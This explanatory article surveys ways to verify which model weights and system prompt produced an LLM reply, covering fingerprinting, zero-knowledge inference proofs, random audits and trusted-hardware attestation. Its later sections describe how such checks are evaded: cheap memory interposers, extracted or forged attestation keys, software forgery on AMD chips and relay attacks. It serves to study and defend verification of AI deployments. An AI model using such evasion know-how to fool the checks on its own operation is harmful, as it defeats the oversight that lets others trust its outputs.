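Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so d is small when the original lists are close. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Detecting an 8-bit cache equally well in Llama 3.1 8B took about 0.3 bytes per token, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with provider and verifier on different chips, it took 7.25 bytes, compared with 32.

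A fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. The pump maker's staff could write a reply by hand and have the provider run the real model over it, and the fingerprints would be perfect. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating with fingerprints saves nothing, because the provider still has to run the real model. Their own figures make this doubtful. If reading finished text is three to five times faster than writing it, a provider could have a smaller model write the reply, run the real one over it once, and still save much of the computation. The pump maker also isn't trying to save computing time. Token-DiFR would catch both tricks, since text from another source wouldn't match the seed.

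In SVIP, a 2024 protocol for open-weight models, the provider returns a compressed piece of the model's internal state, and the customer compares it with a label that depends on the prompt and a secret value. The secret is meant to stop the provider from passing this check without running the model. *FlashProve-Next* groups SVIP with TOPLOC and DiFR as methods that don't suit the customers of closed models.

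### Proofs that don't require the weights

A cryptographic proof would let the hospital check a reply without having the weights or rerunning the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that the provider can't later match to different weights. As *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes it, the provider then proves for each reply that there are weights W that match the commitment and with which a model of the declared architecture turns input x into output y. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the hospital learns nothing else about W.

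To make the proof, the provider records the intermediate numbers of the computation and commits to them as well. Solberg's system, Sable, records about 600 billion of them for a text of 16,384 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model. The provider encodes these numbers as polynomials and the model's arithmetic as equations between those polynomials. In a number system with q elements, two different polynomials of degree d can agree on at most a fraction d/q of the points. Sable draws its test points at random from a system with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so a false equation almost certainly fails the test. A hash of everything the provider has committed to so far determines each point, so the provider can't choose it and anyone can check the finished proof later.

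The verifier also has to know which model the commitment belongs to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* warns that a provider could commit to weights that need little computation, and the proof would still be valid. *NanoZK* (2026) includes a check of the commitment against the model's announced identity. In Sable, anyone can do this for an open-weight model by recomputing the commitment from the published file. For a closed model, a series of valid proofs shows that the same weights produced every reply, but someone else has to vouch for what those weights are.

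Rounding is a problem here too, because the equations have to hold exactly. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On knowledge and mathematics tests, the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. These losses are small for most customers, but strictly speaking, the hospital would get proof about a close approximation of the named model.

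### How much proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran zkLLM, a 2024 system for proving language model inference, on a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens. Proving took 48 seconds, or 249 times as long as running the model. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues had repeated an estimate from TOPLOC, based on zkLLM, that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, although a prover can handle a whole text at once.

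Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that Anthropic researchers built with outside collaborators. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model with published figures for proving inference, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One GPU processes about 110 tokens per second, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once for roughly 16 million requests. The cost per GPU was 72 to 94 times that of ordinary serving.

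By default, however, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. Solberg points out that an optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser criterion, and that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. A truncated reply also passes as complete, so "We accept, provided you pay in advance" could be cut to "We accept" and still have a valid proof.

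Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including where it stops and how the seed determined each token. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

| Method | What the provider sends | What the check covers | Extra cost for the provider | Largest model tested |
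|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The reply and its seed | Model, input and sampling, within a tolerance | None | 30 billion parameters |
| Activation-DiFR | About 0.3 to 7 bytes per token | Model and input, but not who wrote the text | Very small | 30 billion |
| FlashProve | 18.8 MB | One token by default | 72 to 94 times ordinary serving | 400 billion |
| Sable | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | Whole reply, exactly | 41 to 50 times its own serving program | 32 billion |

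The last two figures aren't directly comparable because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial setup with eight GPUs, while Sable's is the program that runs its whole-number model. Solberg compares the two systems by time per token per active parameter. By that measure, they are about equally fast when Sable proves a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster when Sable proves a model that, like Maverick, uses only some of them.

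### Checking only some replies

A proof or a rerun covers only one reply, so the pump maker could cheat on any reply it knows the hospital won't check.

To prevent this, the hospital can have the pump maker commit to every reply before it knows which ones the hospital will check. With each reply, the pump maker would send a digest of the full input, the hidden reasoning and the seed. The hospital would later pick some replies at random, and an auditor would ask for the records behind their digests. The pump maker couldn't change a record without changing its digest, and the hospital would treat a missing record as a failure.

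If the pump maker cheats in a share c of its replies and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

| Share of replies with cheating | 10 checked | 100 checked | 1,000 checked | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 299 |
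| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a dishonest reply. If a check does so only with probability d, c becomes c × d. If 10% of replies are dishonest and d is 0.5, 29 checks have a 77% chance of catching the pump maker, instead of 95%. The chance of a false accusation also grows with the number of checks. If an auditor tests 100 honest replies separately and each has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. To reduce that risk, the auditor would need a stricter threshold for each reply or a single test for all of them together.

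*FlashProve-Next* applies the same arithmetic within a single reply. The provider runs the model as usual, commits to a record of the computation, and proves only random pieces of it. If at least half of the work is wrong, k samples all miss the bad part with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ, or about one in a million for twenty samples. Twenty are too few, however, because a hash picks the samples, and a dishonest provider can keep altering its record on its own machines until the hash picks harmless ones. *FlashProve-Next* allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and uses 105 samples of each kind, so the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or 2⁻⁴¹.

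*FlashProve-Next* avoids the whole-number version of the model, but under its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples of each kind and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and somebody could still insert "not" before "binding". The method is designed for customers who suspect that the provider is running a cheaper model, and for them the tolerance matters much less. It is also at an early stage, and a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes 450 seconds.

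*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a kind of sampling that takes much less computation. The provider commits to the whole computation, a step that took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and reveals only the numbers along a path through the model. The proof is about 3.4 MB and takes 12 milliseconds to check. A single proof of this kind is weaker evidence than a proof of the full computation, so the method suits a service that answers many requests better than it suits one decisive reply.

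The hospital's negotiation might take 400 replies, and perhaps only one of them withdraws an accepted offer. An auditor who checked 100 at random would have a one-in-four chance of including that reply. The hospital should therefore have every reply that makes, accepts or withdraws an offer checked before it pays, and sample only the rest. At Sable's price, proving all 400 would cost about $26 if none involved more than 4,096 tokens. That is negligible for a $2 million order, but someone would first have to adapt Sable, which supports Qwen models, to `deepseek-flash`.

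## How trusted hardware ties a model and prompt to a reply

A processor with a trusted execution environment can sign a statement about the software it is running. If that software runs the model, it can also report which weights, prompt and messages produced a reply. The hospital can then check a signature instead of rerunning the model. The provider's overhead is usually a few percent, far below that of cryptographic proofs, but the hospital has to trust the chip makers. The next section covers attacks on this hardware.

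Most services on such hardware are designed to assure customers that nobody else can read their data. They can do that without identifying the model or the prompt, so the hospital may learn much less than it needs from a valid signature.

### From start-up to the signed report

Suppose for now that the hospital connects directly to the server that runs the pump maker's model. The server is a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the processor itself manages. The data centre's staff can start and stop the machine, but if they read its memory, they see only scrambled data.

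As the machine starts, the processor records a digest of each piece of software it loads. Cohere, an AI developer that also hosts models for other companies, uses Intel's version of this hardware (TDX) and AMD's (SEV-SNP). Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains which of Intel's registers covers what. One holds the digest of the virtual firmware, the first code to run. Others cover the firmware's settings, the kernel of the operating system and the start-up parameters, and the last one covers the inference software and its configuration. Software can add to these later registers but can't erase them, because the processor hashes each addition together with the old value:

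new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the new component)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If a machine has loaded a tampered kernel, loading a clean one afterwards can't hide that.

The model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, which has to be verified as genuine separately from the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which it encrypts its traffic with the main processor and signs its own report. A checker uses this report to confirm that NVIDIA made the chip, that debugging is off, and that the firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values. Tinfoil rents out models on such hardware, and its *Backend infrastructure* describes how the virtual machine checks the GPU during start-up and aborts if the check fails. A client who verifies the main processor's report therefore indirectly verifies the GPU too. Cohere instead has both chips' evidence checked against one policy.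 The GPU's measurements cover only its firmware and drivers, so a genuine GPU passes whichever model it holds.

The hospital also needs to know that the report isn't an old recording. It sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the hardware includes it in what it signs:

σ = Sign(H(code), nonce)

The signing key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The hospital checks the signature, looks for its own nonce, and compares the measurement, H(code), with the value it expected. On AMD machines, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, Cohere's customer-side software sends the nonce and evaluates the answer. On Intel machines, the online service Intel Trust Authority does this and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes.

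So far the hospital knows only that some machine, somewhere, is running the right software. Its messages could still go to a different one. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for serving models confidentially, prevents this with a field in the report that the virtual machine can fill in. The machine generates a pair of keys at start-up and keeps the private one in its protected memory. The signed report then contains

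SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

where SHA-512 is a standard hash function and the nonce comes from the verifier. The client recomputes this value from the public key it received. If somebody has swapped in another key, the values differ and the client refuses to connect. Otherwise it uses the key to encrypt its request, which only the attested machine can read.

### Where the weights enter

The hospital could carry out all of these checks on a machine running the wrong model. Server programs read the weights from disk after the machine has started, and the same program can serve many models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, deliberately makes the protected program a general-purpose loader that contains no weights, so the program's measurement stays the same whichever model it loads.

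Tinfoil (2026) closes the gap with a tool called Modelwrap, which divides the model's files into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash is left. For 140 GB of weights, there are about 34 million blocks and four rounds of grouping. Changing one bit anywhere changes the root hash, but checking one block requires only the hashes on its path to the root. Storing 32 bytes of hash for every 4,096 bytes of data adds about 0.8% to the size.

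Tinfoil writes the root hash into a configuration file and puts that file's digest into the start-up parameters that the processor measures. This measurement ties the machine to specific weights before any of them are in memory. When the server program loads the weights, the Linux kernel's dm-verity feature checks every block against the root hash and returns an error instead of the data if a block doesn't match.

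Anyone can download a public model, run Modelwrap on it and compare the root hash with the one in the attested configuration. If the pump maker used such a service, the hospital could tell DeepSeek's September weights from the October ones even though both were named `deepseek-flash`. It could also detect an 8-bit copy, which most behavioural tests miss, because the copy's files would produce a different root hash. The measured configuration must also cover the serving settings, since some servers can lower the precision of the weights while loading them.

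When the weights are secret, the root hash shows only that the model hasn't changed since an earlier check, as with Sable's commitments.

A simpler approach is to have the program hash the weights in protected memory when it starts. This took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the system that Duddu and He (2026) describe in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. At that speed, a 554 GB model such as Kimi K2 would take more than half an hour. If the program instead hashed a file on an ordinary disk and read it again later, the machine's owner could replace the file in between. Hashing the copy in protected memory prevents this, as does checking each block as the program reads it.

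### Where the prompt enters

The system prompt usually arrives even later than the weights, as part of the request. An operator could write it into the measured configuration, so any edit would change the measurement. Otherwise the program has to hash the prompt for each reply and include the digest in a signed statement.

Duddu and He's system does this. They designed it for parties who don't trust each other but want a model to work on their combined data, such as two banks comparing their lists of suspicious accounts. The program makes three signed statements, which in slightly simplified form are:

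1. Model: σ_M = Sign(H(θ), nonce), where θ is the weights, including any adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the model).
2. Inputs: σ_in = Sign(H(x), nonce), with a separate digest for each party's input x.
3. Inference: σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce), where π is the system prompt and y is the output.

Suppose the pump maker's model ran in such a system and replied "We accept your offer of $3 million." The hospital hashes the disclosed prompt, its own messages, the reply, and the signed statements about the model and inputs, in the order the system used, and compares the result with the digest in σ_inf. If the real prompt also contained "offers above $2 million are not binding", the digests would differ and the check would fail. Because σ_inf covers the statements about the model and the inputs, the pump maker can't take them from an honest run and attach them to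 a reply from a different run.

The hospital only checks whether the digest matches exactly, so it needs no tolerance for rounding and no statistics. It doesn't need the weights either. But an extra space in the pump maker's copy of the prompt would make a genuine reply fail the check. If a prompt contains the current date and time, as Anthropic's published prompts do, the hospital would also need the exact values that the model received.

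Here too, the hospital needs to choose the nonce. If the pump maker chose this number, it could save a signed reply from Monday and present it on Friday as the answer to an identical message.

Some inputs may be secret. The pump maker might give the model a confidential list of production costs, and the hospital would see a digest of the list but not the list. An instruction about $2 million would work just as well in that list as in the system prompt. Duddu and He assume that the owner of a private input publishes a digest in advance. The digest fixes which document the model read but doesn't reveal whether that document contains instructions. An auditor whom both companies trust could read the document and confirm its digest.

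Duddu and He's system also has a second model check every output for private information and a third rewrite any output that fails. Each step gets its own signed statement, so a verifier can tell whether the main model or the rewriter wrote the text it received. A service that passes some requests to a different model, as Anthropic's does with Fable 5, could use the same technique to show which model wrote each reply.

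Encrypted connections like *OpenPcc*'s can't replace these signatures if the hospital isn't connected to the server itself. The client and server in *OpenPcc* derive the same session key, and either can encrypt messages with it, so the pump maker, as the client, could write a reply itself and make it look like the server's. A signature made with a key that exists only inside the attested machine can't be forged this way, and the pump maker can forward it to anyone.

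All of this depends on the program reporting the correct digest, because the processor signs whatever digest the program gives it without checking it against the prompt. A modified program could run one prompt and report the digest of another, and the signature would still be valid. The only defence is the measurement of the program, which would change with the modification.

### What the measurement stands for

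The measurement is a long string of digits, and the hospital needs to know that it belongs to a program that reports prompts accurately. Reading the program's source code isn't enough, because the operator may have compiled different code.

Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time or the build downloads a newer version of a library. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that without a reproducible build, whoever controls the build could add a hidden function, and the other parties couldn't rule it out. Where a build isn't reproducible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or relying on an outside organisation's assurance.

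An auditor working for the hospital could read the source and confirm that the program takes the prompt from one place, hashes all of it and adds nothing. The auditor would then compile the program and compare measurements. The auditor has to do this only once per version, and the result applies to every reply that version signs.

Public logs guard against an operator showing auditors one version and running another for a particular customer. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If clients accept only measurements that appear in the log, the measurement of a special version for that customer has to appear there too. Tinfoil uses an automatic process on GitHub to build its releases and enter the signed measurements in Sigstore, a public logging service. Cohere publishes signed lists of approved measurements through the same service.

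Apple uses its own log for Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from iPhones and Macs that are too demanding for the device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a device sends its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update comes out, so a version could handle requests for almost three months before outside researchers can inspect it. They also get compiled software and only part of the source, so they can't rebuild it, as *OpenPcc* notes.

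A version can appear in a log without anyone having examined it, and clients can rely on the log too much. Requests to Tinfoil first reach a router, which runs in its own protected machine and checks each model server before forwarding requests to it. The router's measured code assigns each model name a fixed public repository, but accepts the latest release in that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with new weights, and a client that verified only the router would not detect the change. To detect it, a client can request the release and measurement that the router currently accepts and compare them with the version it audited.

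### What clients of real designs can check

| Design | Status | Software | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenPcc* | Prototype | Measurements of an open build | Not identified | Not identified |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Design on paper | A general-purpose loader | Not identified | Not identified |
| Apple | In use | Releases in Apple's log | Protected from tampering, but no public digest promised | Not identified |
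| Cohere | Beta service | Approved measurements in a public log | Part of the overall measurement, according to Cohere | Not identified |
| Tinfoil | Commercial service | Open build in a public log | Identified by root hash | Not identified |
| Duddu and He | Prototype | Measured program | Identified by digest | Identified by digest |

The commercial services don't identify the system prompt because the paying customer writes it. Only a third party like the hospital would need evidence of which prompt was used.

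*OpenPcc* checks the signature, the hardware's state, the software's measurements and the encryption key. None of these checks includes a digest of the weights. The prototype served Llama 3 8B, but its client would accept the same machine with another model on its disk unless the operator had included the weights in the measured image.

*OpenPcc* also grades six other designs on seven properties, such as encryption, anonymity and reproducible builds, but not on whether a client can tell which model is running. The grades are a rough guide at best, because they contradict the accompanying text in places. *OpenPcc* credits Anthropic's design with remote attestation in the text but not in the table. It also faults Google in the text for controlling its own root of trust, yet gives it full marks in the table.

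Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design ties the weights to the hardware for the benefit of the model's owner. The weights are stored encrypted on disk. To get the decryption key, the protected program sends its signed report and a fresh public key to a key server. The server checks the report and encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can use it. The owner can be confident that the weights reach only the approved program. A customer learns that the approved program is running but not which weights it received.

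Cohere gives customers the most detailed evidence about software. Its list of checks has no separate entry for the weights, but Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements. If so, matching a measurement to an approved release also confirms the model, provided the release makes clear which model it contains. Every response comes with a certificate that the customer can keep. The certificate describes the hardware, software and policy behind the response. Cohere doesn't describe it as covering the text of the prompt or the reply, so the pump maker could show the hospital a genuine certificate next to a reply from somewhere else.

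Apple aims to keep users' data private, even from its own staff. Each request specifies which model to use, and Apple protects the model's files from tampering in the same way as its code. But Apple's promise to publish measurements covers code, so users have no digest that distinguishes one version of a model from the next. According to ConductAtlas's copy of the contents of Apple's security guide, the guide also has a section on settings and assets that the servers can receive while running.

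*OpenPcc* also criticises Apple for both operating the service and making the chips that sign its attestations, so a user who distrusts Apple gains little from the signature. Apple says an outside observer monitors its checks on new servers, and it has published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on its controls over that process (Apple, 2026). According to InfoQ (2026), the version of Private Cloud Compute that Apple announced for Google's data centres in June 2026 requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak a user's data.

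Even open designs depend on some closed software. Cohere acknowledges in its *Security Model* that customers can't inspect some of the low-level firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud company. Biderman, Narayan and Ré had to run the private chat demonstration in *Mind the Trust Gap* on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the code that manages virtual machines is closed, and they concede that users would have to trust Azure. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wants providers to allow attestation of everything a user has to trust.

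Protected hardware also achieves little if nobody checks its reports. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes deployments in which the machines offer protection but the systems that rely on them never verify it. An operator could switch such a machine to older or misconfigured software, and the other systems would keep sending it data.

### What it costs

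The GPU calculates at full speed in confidential mode. The extra time comes mainly from encrypting all the instructions and data that pass between the CPU and GPU. Each instruction finishes quickly in a small model, so this traffic takes up a larger share of the total time than in a large model.

| Source | Set-up | Extra cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEEChat | PyTorch on an H100, not optimised | 1.87 times as slow | No protection |
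| TEEChat | Optimised, over 30 billion parameters | 1% longer delay | No protection |
| Biderman and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 4 to 16 requests at once | 28.5% slowdown | Same GPU, protection off |
| Biderman and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 4 to 16 requests at once | 4.6% slowdown | Same GPU, protection off |
| *OpenPcc* | Llama 3 8B, wait for the first token | 6.73% (median) | Same service, protection off |
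| *OpenPcc* | Llama 3 8B, speed of later tokens | 3.78% (median) | Same service, protection off |
| Duddu and He | Hashing and hardware signatures only | 0.02% to 0.18% | Same system, already protected |
| Tinfoil | Loading the weights from a fast disk | About 80% longer | Loading without verification |

*Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, which comes from the same project as Biderman and colleagues' work, describes a system called TEEChat. TEEChat had a 1.87-fold slowdown when it ran ordinary PyTorch code (PyTorch is the most common software for running neural networks) on protected hardware without adapting it. The project reduced the slowdown by sending fewer instructions and less data between the chips.

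The percentages in *OpenPcc* are medians over 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The wait for the first token grew by 28.9% for a single request of 32 tokens, but by less than 1%, from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, for 64 simultaneous requests of 1,024 tokens each. Biderman and colleagues, however, found that the overhead rose considerably at 32 or more simultaneous requests. The two teams used different software and measured different things, so a busy provider would have to run its own test.

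*OpenPcc* spends about two seconds obtaining a fresh report, mostly on exchanges with Intel's and NVIDIA's online services. One report can serve many requests, so with n requests per report the cost of attestation per request is

2,032/n + 1.53 milliseconds

or about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and under 4 for 1,000.

A hospital that wants a signature on every reply can use a faster method than having the hardware sign each one. Duddu and He have the hardware sign one statement, which certifies a signing key that the program has just created in protected memory. The program then signs each reply with that key. In one of their three applications, this took about half a millisecond per party, compared with 6 to 11 milliseconds when the hardware signed each time, though even 11 milliseconds is hardly noticeable in a reply that takes two seconds. Their percentages in the table are low partly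 because the system they measured also runs the models that check and rewrite outputs.

They can also cover several parties with one hardware signature. The program hashes each party's query and answer, combines the hashes in a tree like Tinfoil's, and has the hardware sign the root. With four parties A, B, C and D, the root is

H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

where L_A is the hash for party A, and so on. Party C can verify its own answer with just L_D and H(L_A, L_B), which don't reveal the other parties' texts as long as the program mixes a random value into each hash.

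### Closed models on trusted hardware

Apple probably comes closest to offering a leading closed model in this way. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres until June 2026. It now also uses Google's cloud, with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and, according to CIO Dive (2026), Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the models build on the technology behind Google's Gemini. But the system serves Apple's own features, and its guarantees concern users' privacy.

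Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* found no source code or compiled software that outsiders could inspect. Anthropic helped write the 2025 design but, according to *OpenPcc*, hasn't published an implementation. No public service appears to let customers of Claude or GPT-6 verify which weights produced their replies.

Cohere sells attested hosting of closed models, but mostly of small and specialised ones. *Supported Models* lists Cohere's search, document-reading and speech models and a small coding model, each of which runs on a single H100. Its main Command models aren't on the list. Customers can also run open-weight models from families such as Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS, but not DeepSeek's, so the pump maker couldn't run `deepseek-flash` there.

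NVIDIA has published a reference design for running closed models on a customer's own machines. The weights arrive encrypted, and both the developer and the customer can verify the protected environment before the developer's key decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lets the developer choose the approved measurements, so the customer still has to trust the developer's claim about which model is inside.

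The pump maker can prove which model it runs more easily than a company that uses Claude can, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The pump maker could run those weights on rented confidential machines and give the hospital a root hash to compare with the public files. To prove its prompt as well, it would need software that signs the prompt and reply together. Duddu and He's version of this software is a research prototype that they have tested only on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

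## What can go wrong with hardware attestation

A signed report is good evidence about the pump maker's agent only if the owner of the machine can't access the signing key or change what the hardware measures. The report also has to come from the machine that generates the replies, the measured program has to do what it appears to do, and the chip's manufacturer has to be honest. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that several of these conditions can fail on hardware that cloud companies use today.

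### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the memory sits on separate modules that plug into the motherboard. Someone who can open the server can insert a small device called an interposer between a module and the motherboard. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, and companies that relied on the hardware often dismissed these attacks as laboratory exercises.

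The equipment has since become much cheaper. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an interposer costing less than 50 euros that reached protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. It worked only with DDR4, the older generation of server memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked Intel servers that also used DDR4.

The WireTap researchers then turned to DDR5, the current generation of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup that hobbyists could build from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The researchers used it to extract attestation keys from Intel servers that counted as fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign a report containing any measurement, even for an unprotected machine. The researchers ran a chat interface for a language model on such a machine, and it passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation.

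Researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. The faster signing method in Duddu and He's system depends on such a key. A pump maker with a copy of that key could sign any reply together with the digest of any prompt.

A newer device can forge attestation without stealing a key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built from $159 worth of parts, not counting labour and research. Installing it takes minutes, and after that the attacker works entirely through software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate one, which the genuine hardware then signed. Intel's stronger memory protection mode doesn't prevent this. The device also interferes with protected machines on AMD servers, but the researchers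 report forged attestation only on Intel's.

Neither Intel nor AMD has promised to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products don't defend against physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

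### When the owner of the machine is the suspect

Intel and AMD assume that the server is in a data centre whose operator keeps strangers away from it. That is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company and worries about hackers or a curious administrator. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use this hardware because their users don't want to trust the operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

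The hospital is in the same position as BuilderNet's users. If the pump maker owns the server, the company under suspicion has physical access to it and can install a device without an accomplice or a break-in. The $159 cost is small compared with an order worth $2 million. The hospital's main protection is that the attack takes rare skills, and that protection is weakening because the DDRop designs are now public.

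Renting the server from a large cloud company makes cheating much harder, since the pump maker would need help from someone inside the data centre. But an ordinary report doesn't prove where the machine is. The pump maker could buy a second-hand server, extract the key from its chip, and use it to sign reports for an unprotected machine in its own office. If the hospital accepts a report from any genuine chip, one compromised chip anywhere is enough to deceive it.

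### Attacks through software

Other attacks need only control of the host's software, including the code that starts the machine. Cloud staff can have this control remotely, and so can anyone who owns a server. *Fabricked* (2026) demonstrates forged attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP hardware. AMD treated this as a flaw it had to fix, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates for four processor series, released between late November and mid-December 2025. Each attestation report includes the firmware version, so the hospital can refuse machines that lack the update.

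The fixes haven't ended the problem. XCA's *BreakFAST* describes another way to forge reports. XCA's *Mior*, published in September 2026, describes one more, which again corrupts the routing of data inside AMD's chips. *SKYFALL*, also from 2026, describes a way to leak data from protected virtual machines rather than forge reports. The leaked data could include a program's signing key.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a problem that updates can't solve on EPYC Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret number, the root seed. For firmware version v, the hardware applies a hash function H to it repeatedly:

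seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

Firmware version 10 gets a seed that the chip has hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets one hashed 244 times. Hashing the version 11 seed once more gives the version 10 seed, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the version 11 seed from the version 10 seed. The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware. The key that signs reports comes from the end of this chain, so someone who breaks into old firmware shouldn't be able to pose as a machine with new firmware.

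Shen and Qin extracted the root seed itself, using only software. With it, an attacker can calculate the key for every version and forge a report that appears to come from a fully updated machine. When they told AMD, the company replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That answer is unconvincing, because AMD's remedy for the older vulnerability relied on reports to show which machines still ran old firmware, and Shen and Qin's attack lets an owner forge that information. The hospital's safest course is to refuse all reports from Milan processors.

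| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel's attestation keys, and a signing key inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | One short visit and $159 of parts | False measurements signed by Intel's hardware |
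| Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Forged reports |
| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software | The secret behind all of a chip's report-signing keys |

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the hospital could receive a genuine report from one machine while exchanging messages with another. The pump maker might run the disclosed prompt on one server and forward that server's reports to the hospital, but generate the replies on a different one. Security researchers call this a relay attack.

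The usual defence against relaying ties the report to the encrypted connection. Most internet connections use TLS, a protocol that begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. Several systems put the attestation report into this handshake. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of binding the report to the handshake, such as including the server's public key, a random number from the client, or both. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, they found that none of the seven prevents relaying. *OpenPcc*, which they didn't analyse, also includes both the client's number and the server's key in its reports.

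The official entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing. According to the entry, as Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reproduces it, the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the server uses in the handshake. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, that requires physical access or an advanced attack on the processor. Sardar and colleagues reply that a key can also leak if the software generated it from poor random numbers. They cite a flaw in some AMD processors that returned insufficiently random values while signalling success, but they don't show that it exposed a key in any of these systems.

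Extracting the key is very hard for a hacker on the internet, but the interposers make it much easier for a pump maker that owns the server.

The affected developers have mostly accepted the finding:

| System | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March, and two more for related flaws in August |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
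| Privasys | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September |
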